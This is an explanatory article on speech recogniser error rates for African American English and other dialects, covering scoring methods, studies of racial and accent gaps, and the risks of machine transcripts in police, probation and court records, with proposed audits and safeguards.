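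3. Run a few dozen dialect sentences through the normaliser and read what comes out. Add missing spellings, such as "gon" for "going to", and make "ain't" count as one word against "aren't". Keep "mhm" if answers matter. Publish the code with the score.
4. Mark fillers and repetitions as optional and unintelligible passages as wildcards. Do not make a change to dialect grammar optional in the main score.
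5. Report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately. List long invented passages as well. Sedukhin and Kostin count a run of more than four inserted words as only four, so that one runaway output does not distort the average. That makes sense for ranking recognisers, but a court or a hospital needs to know that the passage exists.
6. Mark each place where a speaker used the dialect features that matter most. Count how often the recogniser kept the feature, how often it standardised it, and how often it wrote something else.
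7. Play back a sample of the errors, including places where every recogniser disagrees with the reference. If the reference is wrong, correct it and score all the recognisers again.

Step 6 needs a comparison group. A recogniser that often drops "is" from everybody's speech would seem to preserve the null copula very well. The test should therefore include places where the same speakers did say the verb. Invented results for two recognisers might look like this:

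| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker left the verb out (200 places) | 150 kept, 20 verb added, 30 other errors | 40 kept, 140 verb added, 20 other errors |
| Speaker said the verb (200 places) | 160 kept, 15 verb dropped, 25 other errors | 185 kept, 0 verb dropped, 15 other errors |

Recogniser B makes fewer other errors and would probably have the lower WER on most recordings, but it standardises 70% of the null copulas, against 10% for A. B might suit someone dictating a business letter in standard English, while A would be safer for a linguist or a police interview. With 200 places, a measured rate of 40% could easily be off by seven points by chance, and by more if a few speakers supply most of the examples, so small differences between recognisers should not decide which one to use.

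Step 7 follows a method that Sedukhin and Kostin used on their own test set. They displayed the output of several recognisers beside the reference. Where many recognisers made the same "mistake", they checked the reference and often found it was wrong. Agreement between recognisers is weaker evidence for dialect. If they were all trained on standardised transcripts, they will all write "police are always messing with me", and an annotator who trusts the majority will add "are" to a correct reference. The annotator should decide by listening to the recording.

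## Comparing error rates between groups of speakers

A developer with a good reference can also use it to check whether a recogniser works worse for some speakers than for others. Suppose the WER is 30% for one group and 15% for another. The recogniser may be less accurate on the first group's speech, but faults in the reference may also cause correct output to be counted as errors, or one set of recordings may be noisier. A company that misjudges the cause could collect thousands of hours of speech when it needed to correct its transcripts.

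### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known comparison is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from the CORAAL collection, and those with white speakers came from Voices of California. The Black speakers lived in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The team used 2,141 short passages from each group, 19.8 hours in all, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the passage's length.

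The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser, the most accurate, had rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The WER was above 50%, which made the output useless, in 23% of the Black speakers' passages and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The reference transcripts treated pronunciation and grammar differently. The team changed "aks" to "ask", "gonna" to "going to" and "tryna" to "trying to", so a recogniser could use the standard spellings without being marked wrong. The team also removed fillers and swear words. None of the published cleaning rules changes grammar, and the transcripts kept sentences such as "he a pastor", so writing "he's a pastor" counted as an error.

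That convention can explain only a little of the gap. A linguist coded 150 of the Black speakers' passages and found an average of half a grammatical feature of AAE per 47-word passage. If the recognisers had standardised every feature, and each change had counted as one error, the WER would have risen by about one percentage point (0.5/47), but the gap was 16 points. Repetitions could matter more, because the cleaning rules removed "um" but not repeated words, and different people had transcribed the two collections. If CORAAL's transcribers kept more repetitions than California's did, the comparison counted some of that difference as recognition errors.

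Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The human transcripts of each pair were identical.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
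| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Differences in grammar or transcription style can't explain this gap, because the reference transcripts match word for word. The error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high. The gap was about 10 percentage points instead of 16, but the six-point difference doesn't measure how much the references contributed to the larger gap. The matched phrases were also short and ordinary, and every system did better on them for both groups.

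### Tapes and microphones

Recordings of identical phrases can still differ. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while the other four sites used digital recorders. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested the effect of this difference using OpenAI's Whisper. Its word error rate was 56% on the Princeville interviews and between 25% and 27% on two CORAAL collections from Georgia. On 316 utterances by Princeville residents from a professionally recorded documentary about the town, the rate was 29%.

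Poor tape probably accounts for much of Princeville's error rate, though people may also speak more carefully to a film crew. Tape quality can't account for the whole racial gap. In the 2020 data, the median error rate was 31% in Washington, where interviewers had used digital equipment, against 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County. Rochester's was 20%, close to the Californian rates, and its speakers used the fewest AAE features, about 5 per hundred words compared with 9 in Washington and 19 in Princeville. This pattern suggests that dialect contributes to the gap, but Princeville had both the strongest dialect and the worst recordings, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

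Li and colleagues also checked whether high error rates came from harmless rewording, using software that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. Of 766 utterances with a WER above 80%, 247 had transcripts at least moderately close in meaning to the reference. The other 519 did not, so most of these high error rates reflected real transcription failures.

### What read speech can and can't show

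When everybody reads the same script, it serves as the reference, so no transcriber has to decide whether to keep a repetition or a null copula. The text is also equally difficult for every group. Speakers occasionally misread, and a text normaliser can mishandle a spelling, but a gap in error rates on read speech mostly reflects recognition failures. However, a script in standard English contains no dialect grammar, and people may pronounce words more formally when they read aloud, so the test can miss problems that occur in conversation.

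Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided another weakness of the 2020 comparison by using read speech from a single region. Their 16 speakers, all from Washington State, read words inside the sentence "write ___ today". Four commercial recognisers, in their 2022 versions, then transcribed the recordings. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama tribe and 23% for Mexican Americans. IBM's recogniser had a rate of 21% for both African American and white speakers.

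Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, remains a primary source of bias. Their experiment could not compare pronunciation with grammar, because every sentence had the same grammar. It does suggest that accent alone can produce a gap, but each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change a group's average a lot. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, had also confirmed a racial gap in a reading task and looked for its source in speech rhythm.

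### What a missing verb does to the error rate

Researchers need conversational speech to measure what dialect grammar adds to error rates. Mojarad and Tang ran five publicly available recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. They compared utterances with a null copula to utterances in which the speaker said "is" or "are". They also compared utterances with and without consonant cluster reduction, as in "tes" for "test".

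| Recogniser | Overall WER | Extra WER with a null copula |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, trained on 250 hours | 56.4% | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, trained on 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9% | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1% | 13.0 points |
| Whisper, smallest English version | 28.5% | 11.7 points |

Kaldi is an older design that uses one program to match sounds and another to predict word sequences. The extra errors in the last column come from utterances without consonant clusters, so the two features could not be confused.

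Consonant cluster reduction raised an utterance's WER by about three points at most, and for four of the five recognisers the effect disappeared once the researchers counted each utterance only once. The reduction mainly affected recognition of the reduced word itself. When an utterance had both features, their combined effect was roughly the sum of the two, but the estimates are imprecise and allow for an effect up to four points larger than that or eight points smaller.

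The larger version of each system had a lower overall word error rate but a bigger null copula effect, so a system can improve on average without improving on a particular problem. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether the increase in the effect was statistically significant, and the only Whisper model they tested was the smallest, so the result doesn't show that large models in general fail on dialect grammar.

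The recognisers may have inserted "is" or "are" where the verb was missing, which would count as an error against CORAAL's transcripts. The experiment did not establish this, because Mojarad and Tang measured the error rate of the whole utterance and did not examine what the recognisers wrote at that point. One inserted word in an utterance of seven to ten words would raise its WER by 10 to 14 points, so insertion alone could produce the effect if the utterances were about that long.

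Two other results suggest that other causes contributed. When an utterance had a null copula, all five recognisers were also less likely to transcribe words with consonant clusters correctly elsewhere in it. The effect was as large for wav2vec 2.0, which ran without a separate program for predicting words, as for the systems that had one. Some of the effect may come from the recordings. CORAAL's interviews date from 1966 to 2019, the null copulas were not spread evenly across them, and the analysis did not adjust for this. People who leave out the verb may also use other AAE features more often.

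### Sixteen systems in four years

Developers often hope that larger systems with more training data will close such gaps without any special effort. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight datasets, seven of them scripted, with speakers from Britain and Ireland and people who had learned English as a second language. None of the datasets was designed to test AAE. For each one, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER.

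Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap in error rates ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented speakers. It fell reliably over time on only two datasets. On the British and Irish set, the gap then grew with each of the four most recent systems and returned to its average for the period. On the American and Vietnamese-accented set, the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

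Many of the errors would count as errors under any transcription policy. For example, when a speaker whose first language was the Ugandan language Nkore read "the salt shaker is empty", Canary, a 2025 system from NVIDIA, wrote "the sword sheikah is empty". The first large version of Whisper, from 2022, transcribed the sentence correctly.

The size of the gaps is less certain. The researchers picked the worst-scoring accent after seeing the scores, and with as many as 22 accents in a dataset, some will do badly partly by chance. In the one unscripted dataset, the American speech was a single recording of one of the researchers. The lack of a trend on the other six datasets is also weak evidence that the gap did not change. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must reach about 0.5 to pass the usual significance test, so a slow decline could go unnoticed.

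Metzger and colleagues have better evidence that progress is less reliable for some accents. They looked at every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. In one dataset, the word error rate rose in these cases by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore-accented speakers and 2.7 points for Americans. The average increase was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. In the largest setback, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than the version of Whisper released five months earlier, though Meta had built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to beat Whisper at English.

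Newer figures for Black speakers give a mixed picture. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares error rates by ethnicity for several recognisers, including some that use a large language model to write the transcript:

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper, small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
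| Whisper, large (version 3) | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion parameters | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Larger versions of Whisper had a much smaller gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. Qwen3-ASR, a newer system from Alibaba, has a lower error rate than the large Whisper for both groups, but its error rate is three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. A Black customer would therefore do better with Qwen3-ASR, even though Whisper's error rates are more equal. An audit should report the error rates themselves as well as the gap.

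### Weighing the explanations

Koenecke and colleagues thought the most likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. The best evidence for this is that adding such audio helps. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) trained a classifier to detect African American English (AAE) in recordings, then used it to build a larger set of AAE speech for further training. This cut the recogniser's word error rate for AAE by 7.7% of its previous value and the disparity by 38.9%. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors teach from transcripts of their sessions. Human transcripts showed that Black tutors had taught better, but machine transcripts hid this. Further training on Black speakers' voices reduced the problem but did not remove it.

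Such gains may not carry over to other recordings. Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, which lowered its average WER on held-out CORAAL utterances from 34% to 27% but raised its WER on the Princeville documentary from 29% to 82%. The model may have learned the peculiarities of the CORAAL recordings and transcripts instead of the dialect.

Older speech recognisers have two parts, an acoustic model that links sounds to words and a language model that predicts the next word. Koenecke and colleagues blamed the acoustic model. Their results for identical phrases strongly support this, because the words were equally predictable whoever said them. This explanation is compatible with a shortage of training data, since an acoustic model trained on little AAE will be bad at recognising it.

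They also ruled out vocabulary as the cause, since the recognisers' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words each group spoke. To examine word prediction, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that are plausible at each point under a language model. They used public language models because they could not inspect the companies' own. Perplexity was lower for the Black speakers' transcripts (45 against 55 under OpenAI's GPT-2), so their words should have been easier to predict.

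That average hides GPT-2's higher perplexity for some phrases in African American English (AAE) than for their standard equivalents, meaning that the model rates them as less likely. Its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". For "where they from" it was 570, compared with 20 for "where are they from". Grammatical features of AAE were rare in the interviews, so a language model could contribute little to the total gap and still be the main reason a recogniser adds "is" to a particular sentence.

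The comparisons between systems don't settle this. In the 2026 figures, wav2vec 2.0 has the largest gap in points but one of the smallest ratios, while Qwen3-ASR, which uses a large language model to write its transcripts, has a small gap but a large ratio. The systems also differ in their training data, so neither pattern isolates the effect of the language model. Mojarad and Tang suggest testing matched systems with and without one.

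Metzger and colleagues argue that the choice of test data is a language policy, whether or not anyone intends it, because it determines whose speech a system has to handle. They counted the English evaluations in the technical reports for the 16 systems they studied, which belong to ten families. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations considered accent diversity, and four of the families had no such evaluations. The count omits Whisper's test on CORAAL, which would raise the 12 to 13. OpenAI published only a single average for CORAAL, so readers could not see that some communities fared much worse than others.

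Benchmarks also protect the speakers they include. When a team adds languages or tasks to a recogniser, it runs the usual tests to check that the system hasn't become much worse at English. If those tests contain mostly standard American speech, the system can get worse for other speakers without anyone noticing. This would explain the large setbacks, but the evidence is indirect. Error rates for standard accents are often close to zero, which may leave less room for large swings, whatever the benchmarks contain. A better test would compare teams that check many accents before release with teams that don't. Unlike the other explanations, the policy explanation is about why companies leave a problem unfixed. A shortage of AAE speech, for example, explains why the recogniser makes errors in the first place.

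### An audit that separates the causes

An organisation that wants to know why a recogniser does worse for AAE speakers could combine the controls that these researchers used separately.

1. Recruit AAE speakers and standard English speakers from the same area, with similar ages and the same balance of men and women. Record everybody in the same room with the same microphone.
2. Have all of them read the same passage of standard English. A gap here is mostly a problem with accent.
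3. Have the AAE speakers also read pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "He a delivery man" and "He's a delivery man". Record what the recogniser writes where the verb is missing and on either side of it. This would answer the question that Mojarad and Tang left open.
4. Record conversations as well, and score them against two references, one that keeps the speakers' grammar and one that standardises it.
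5. If the recogniser has a separate language model, run it with and without that part.
6. To test for scarce data, train one copy of the recogniser further on AAE speech and another on the same amount of standard English from similar recordings. Compare them on AAE recordings from a different source. Only the first copy's extra improvement is evidence that AAE speech was what the recogniser lacked.

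The number of speakers matters more than the number of hours of speech. If individual error rates typically differ from their group's average by six points, then with four speakers in each group, as in the Washington State experiment, chance could move the measured gap by about ten points either way. With 30 speakers in each group, chance could move it by about three points.

Invented results for steps 2 and 4 might look like this:

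| Test | AAE speakers | Standard English speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same passage, read aloud | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Conversation, reference in the speakers' own grammar | 24% | 13% | 11 points |
| Conversation, standardised reference | 22% | 13% | 9 points |

The gap remains even when both groups say the same words, so the recogniser has trouble with the AAE speakers' accents. Two points of the gap in conversation depend on the reference transcript, because they come from places where the recogniser standardised a speaker's grammar. The other five points that conversation adds could come from grammar, vocabulary or faster and more casual pronunciation. The paired sentences in step 3 would show whether grammar contributes. The organisation should repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same recordings whenever the supplier updates the recogniser, because a new version can be worse for some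 speakers even if it is better on average.

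## Checking machine transcripts in policing, courts and probation

A police force can use average error rates to estimate how many mistakes a speech recogniser will make overall, but a criminal case may depend on the transcript of a single conversation. Public bodies that use the software usually promise that a human will check its transcripts. Whether the check works depends on how noticeable the mistakes are and on whether the checker listens to the recording before reading the transcript.

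### Where machine text enters the record

Many American police officers wear body cameras. The camera company Axon sells a program called Draft One, which transcribes the audio and drafts a police report for the officer to edit and approve. Hundreds of departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). In a trial in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of a report's narrative themselves. Prosecutors use these reports when they choose charges and negotiate pleas. Nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so a case can end without anybody playing the recording in court.

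In England and Wales, probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have left prison. The government's own tool, Justice Transcribe, transcribes and summarises their meetings. It was used in over 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and late July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). By mid-September the total had passed 1.5 million, and more than 12,000 officers were using the tool, according to the Ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

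The Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals against immigration decisions, uses a similar tool called Judicial Transcribe to turn spoken evidence and rulings into hearing records. Justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament in January 2026 that tests there had shown "strong accuracy" and that the courts service was piloting automated transcription across all courts, including criminal ones (Parallel Parliament, *Criminal Proceedings*, 2026). In April the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the required standard for Crown Court transcripts, which contractors now produce.

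Rules on these tools are still developing. In the United States they differ between states, and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) maps the orders and policies that state courts have issued on AI. In England and Wales, the College of Policing (2025), the professional body for the police, advises forces on choosing and testing AI tools, but its guidance adds no new obligations. Its *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) is firmer but covers only one product, barring officers from using Microsoft's Copilot to create or edit evidential material without specific approval. According to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*, transcription is among the first priorities of PoliceAI, a new national centre that will also keep a public register of the AI models used in operational policing, with details of how they were tested.

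### Sixty-five minutes of clear speech

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined each error in a set of machine transcripts. They took five minutes of conversation from each of 13 men aged 19 to 29, from Bradford and Leicester. Nine spoke Punjabi English, a British variety influenced by Punjabi, and four came from English-speaking backgrounds. Each man wore his own microphone in a quiet room, and the researchers edited the recordings so that each contained only one speaker. They transcribed the recordings with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that Wagner and colleagues had adapted to write down speech verbatim.

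The researchers found 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the transcripts. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. They then judged whether each substitution kept the speaker's meaning, and 88.5% did not. These are some of the errors:

| What the speaker said | What the recogniser wrote |
|---|---|
| "I did look at that" | "I didn't look at that" |
| "When's he coming?" | "When did you come in?" |
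| "both of us" | "both of you" |
| "I were like- just messing about" | "I don't like just messing about" |
| "Gurmukhi" (a script for writing Punjabi) | "good monkey" |

A reader of the transcript would question "good monkey" but not "I didn't look at that". About a quarter of the substitutions (26.5%) changed the meaning, made sense in context and sounded like what the man had said. That is roughly 210 errors in 65 minutes, or about three a minute. Not all of them matter. The researchers point out that turning "I didn't know that" into "I don't know that" changes the meaning, but whether that is important depends on the case.

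The fourth example in the table shows how dialect can add to the problem. "I were" is ordinary grammar in West Yorkshire. The recogniser replaced it with words that sound quite different but make a standard sentence, so in the transcript the man seems to dislike something he was describing himself doing.

The software was also poor at marking unclear speech. In 69 places the researchers could not reliably tell what the man had said. The software supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. It also left out 11 seconds of one man's speech, about 50 words, again without marking a gap. A human transcriber would normally write "unintelligible" in the 69 places, so a reader would know to go back to the recording.

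The 10% figure is probably too low. It excludes the 69 unintelligible passages. The team counted a wrong phrase as one error, so "some of us" for "summer's" is a single mistake, though the usual word error rate would count three. The team also made the reference transcript by correcting the recogniser's output, so any mistake that all three researchers missed counts as correct.

Their treatment of grammar is open to a different objection. When the recogniser changed "they was" to "they were", they counted it as an error that kept the meaning. The man's meaning was indeed kept, but Bucholtz would dispute that the change is minor, since readers judge a speaker by his grammar, and a police file that standardises one man's speech but not another's treats them differently. A checker who looks only for changes of meaning will not correct "they were".

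The study included no speakers of standard English, so it can't show how much worse the software does for these men. An earlier study by Harrington (2023) compared transcripts of West Yorkshire English and Standard Southern British English. The West Yorkshire transcripts had more errors, and most were substitutions (wrong words), while errors in the southern transcripts were mostly deletions (missing words). Substitutions are more likely to mislead, because a wrong word can pass for something the person said, while a missing word may leave a sentence that looks incomplete.

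Newer recognisers may make fewer errors. The best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard in late November 2026 had an average error rate of 4.4%, though the leading systems' rates on spontaneous speech were still 5% to 12%.

### Who was speaking

Harrington and colleagues chose recordings of one person at a time because recognisers have difficulty telling speakers apart. Body cameras rarely record one person at a time. The microphone is on one officer, while passengers, bystanders and other officers may be several metres away, next to traffic.

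Reid, Abeyta, Piza and colleagues (2026), in *AI vs. human transcription*, compared machine transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body camera videos from a large American police department, covering 73 incidents and about 23 hours. The study separately measured how similar the texts were, whether the software identified the speakers, and whether it matched them correctly. The machine transcripts captured much of the wording but did noticeably worse on the speakers, especially in complicated encounters with several people. If the human editors started from the machine's draft, they may have left in some of its mistakes, which would make the software look more accurate than it was.

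Reid and colleagues consider machine transcripts suitable for searching large amounts of footage, but not for replacing human transcription where it matters who spoke. A search for "knife" will find the right video whoever said the word, but in a report it matters a great deal whether the officer asked about a knife or the suspect mentioned one. In the 1995 police transcript that Bucholtz corrected, a human transcriber had attributed one of the officer's lines to a suspect, even though there were only two speakers.

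In January 2026 a police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing at the scene, and the AI software treated its dialogue as part of the encounter (Northeastern Global News, *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?*, 2026). This error was easy to notice because it was absurd, but a burglary confession from a television drama would be harder to spot in a report about a burglary.

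Using a language model to write a report from a transcript adds another source of error. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, warned that mistakes in transcribing unclear audio can compound the model's own mistakes. In October 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on police who tested Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who checked it against the footage found that she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The speech recogniser may have missed the "no", or the language model may have misread a correct transcript.

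A fluent report can also hide transcription errors. About half of the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues found made no sense, which alerts a reader to the mistake. A language model summarising such a passage may drop the nonsense or turn it into something reasonable, leaving the person checking the summary nothing to question. Harrington and colleagues call for research on this because many public bodies now use transcripts mainly to produce summaries.

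### What a reviewer hears after reading

When someone checks a transcript against a recording, the transcript changes what they hear. This is an example of priming, in which something a person has just seen or heard shapes how they perceive what comes next, usually without their noticing. Listeners always fill in some of what they hear. In a well-known experiment from 1970, Richard Warren replaced a sound in a recorded sentence with a cough, and listeners still heard the missing sound because they could infer it from the context. A transcript supplies that kind of context for every word.

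The effect matters most with poor recordings. In *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (2014), Fraser and Stevenson used a covert recording from an Australian murder case and the plainly inaccurate police transcript from the trial. Listeners who knew about the case were much more likely to accept the transcript. Fraser and Stevenson warned that jurors and others involved in a trial may be affected too. Fraser and Yuko Kinoshita took up that warning in 2021, arguing that unreliable transcripts can mislead lawyers and even judges. Summarising Fraser's work in the University of Melbourne's *Research report*, a research group there writes that a transcript can be "thoroughly unreliable, yet nevertheless highly influential".

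In their own work, Harrington and two colleagues each checked every machine transcript in turn, but they still missed several of the recogniser's errors in the early rounds. They needed several drafts, even though they had phonetic training and knew about priming. Harrington and Tompkinson also ran a pilot study in which people corrected machine transcripts of clear recordings. Fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. A wrong pronoun can make a witness who is describing somebody else appear to be describing themselves.

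Neither result shows how much of the problem is priming. A reviewer may also miss errors because they are bored, in a hurry or used to the software being right. Separating these causes would take an experiment in which some people correct a machine draft and others transcribe the same recording from scratch. Public bodies don't need to wait for the answer, since all of these causes make human review less reliable than promised.

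Review is also unlikely to remove the disadvantage of dialect speakers. Suppose the software gets 5% of words wrong for one group and 10% for another, and the reviewer corrects half the errors in each. The error rates fall to 2.5% and 5%, so the second group's is still twice as high. If the reviewer doesn't know the second group's dialect and corrects only a third of its errors, 6.7% of its words remain wrong, about 2.7 times the first group's rate. Alexander Walker's 2026 comparison found more mistakes for Black English in both human and machine transcripts, so both the software and the reviewer may treat speakers unequally.

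Time pressure also discourages careful review. The Ministry of Justice's June data release on Justice Transcribe forecast that the tool would save about 450,000 hours a year. During the summer of 2026, officers used it at a rate of about 2.4 million meetings a year, so the forecast amounts to roughly 11 minutes a meeting. Replaying half an hour of conversation would take longer than that. Harrington and colleagues note that in practice the officer may check only the summary. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, published in October 2026, presents the tool as a practical example for other public bodies. The Ministry's regular data covers meetings and estimated time saved but not accuracy.

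### Comparing the safeguards

The best protection against priming is a blind second listening by someone who has not seen the machine's version, as in the procedure for disputed recordings. Human transcription typically takes four to ten times as long as the recording, so a probation service could not check every meeting this way, but it could check disputed passages and a random sample.

The service could learn how often its records are wrong, and for whom, by transcribing a random sample of meetings by hand. If meetings last half an hour, sampling one in every thousand would produce about 1,200 hours of audio a year, which would take between 4,800 and 12,000 hours to transcribe. That is 1% to 3% of the time the Ministry expects to save. The sample should include enough speakers of each local dialect to compare them, and the transcribers should know those dialects.

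A quicker method may help with routine checks. The reviewer could play a short stretch of the recording, decide what was said, and only then read the transcript. This takes little more time than reading along with the audio, which is when the transcript most influences what the reviewer hears. Whether it catches more errors needs testing.

Marking doubtful words adds almost no work for reviewers. Many recognisers can estimate a confidence score for each word, and the software could print doubtful words in brackets and leave a marked gap where confidence is very low. This would deal with many of the 57 invented passages if their scores were low. It would help less with "I didn't look at that", because a recogniser can give a high score to a likely sentence that nobody said. Reviewers might also stop checking the unmarked words, so the marks should guide a second listening rather than replace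 it.

Every other safeguard depends on keeping the audio. When the Ministry announced its Crown Court study, Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for courts to keep recordings so that people could check the transcripts, the New Law Journal reported. Recordings of probation meetings also contain private information, such as health problems, family conflicts and other people's names. Organisations could limit who may listen and delete recordings after a fixed period, as long as that period is longer than the time people have to challenge the record. Keeping the audio helps only if another safeguard gives somebody a reason to listen to it.

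The person who spoke often has the best reason to check the transcript. A speech recogniser once wrote "Bradford" as "Brazil", an error that a speaker from Bradford would notice at once. Speakers also remember what they meant, so a faulty transcript is less likely to mislead them than a stranger. But they may regret what they said and want to change it, be afraid to object to a record made by the officer who supervises them, or have trouble reading. Their corrections should therefore appear beside the original text, with the recording available to settle disagreements, and somebody should offer to read the record aloud.

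Researchers who study these risks still want people involved in checking. The University of York's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026) reports that a brief from Harrington's department recommends careful management and human oversight. In a paper for the official probation inspectorate, McClory-Tiarks (2026) supports a framework that managers would have to apply before adopting an AI tool and could use to withdraw a harmful one. Such a framework could require blind samples before a tool is widely used, while it is still easy to stop.

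### Who can correct the record now

The right to correct a transcript depends more on the setting than on how much the speaker has to lose.

| Speaker | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Person filmed by an American officer who uses Draft One | Usually nothing before the report is final: the officer edits and approves it |
| Witness giving a deposition in an American federal civil case | Ask to review the transcript, then list changes and the reasons for them within 30 days |
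| Suspect in England whose interview the police write down by hand | Read the record, and sign it as correct or say where it is wrong |
| Suspect in England whose interview the police record | Receive a copy of the recording if charged |
| Person on probation in England | Ask the probation service to correct inaccurate personal data |

The cases of the two English suspects show a drawback of recording police interviews. Recording protects a suspect far better than an officer's notes, as the Bentley case suggests, but only the older method includes an invitation to check the written version. With a recorded interview, the suspect or a lawyer has to obtain the audio, notice any error in the transcript and raise it.

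The right to have probation records corrected comes from the Data Protection Act 2018, which also covers the police. People have to know what a record contains before they can challenge it, and many never ask to see it. When an authority needs to keep the data as evidence, it restricts how the data is used instead of correcting it. The right does not cover documents that a court creates in criminal proceedings.

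House of Lords committees let witnesses send in corrections to transcripts of their evidence. When the Public Services Committee questioned three police officers about police transcription in September 2025, it first published the session as an uncorrected transcript. The officers could check their own words, but a suspect in one of their interviews might first learn what the transcript said when a barrister read it out in court.

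The American deposition rule would adapt well to machine transcripts. Under it, speakers must submit any changes by a deadline and give reasons for them, and the original answers usually stay on file, so a court can see both versions. A probation service could send each person the summary of a meeting with a simple way to reply, and attach any reply to the record. Police could do the same for witnesses before a report reaches the prosecutor, except where showing them the report would endanger someone or let them tailor their account to other evidence. In those cases police would have to rely on a blind second listening.
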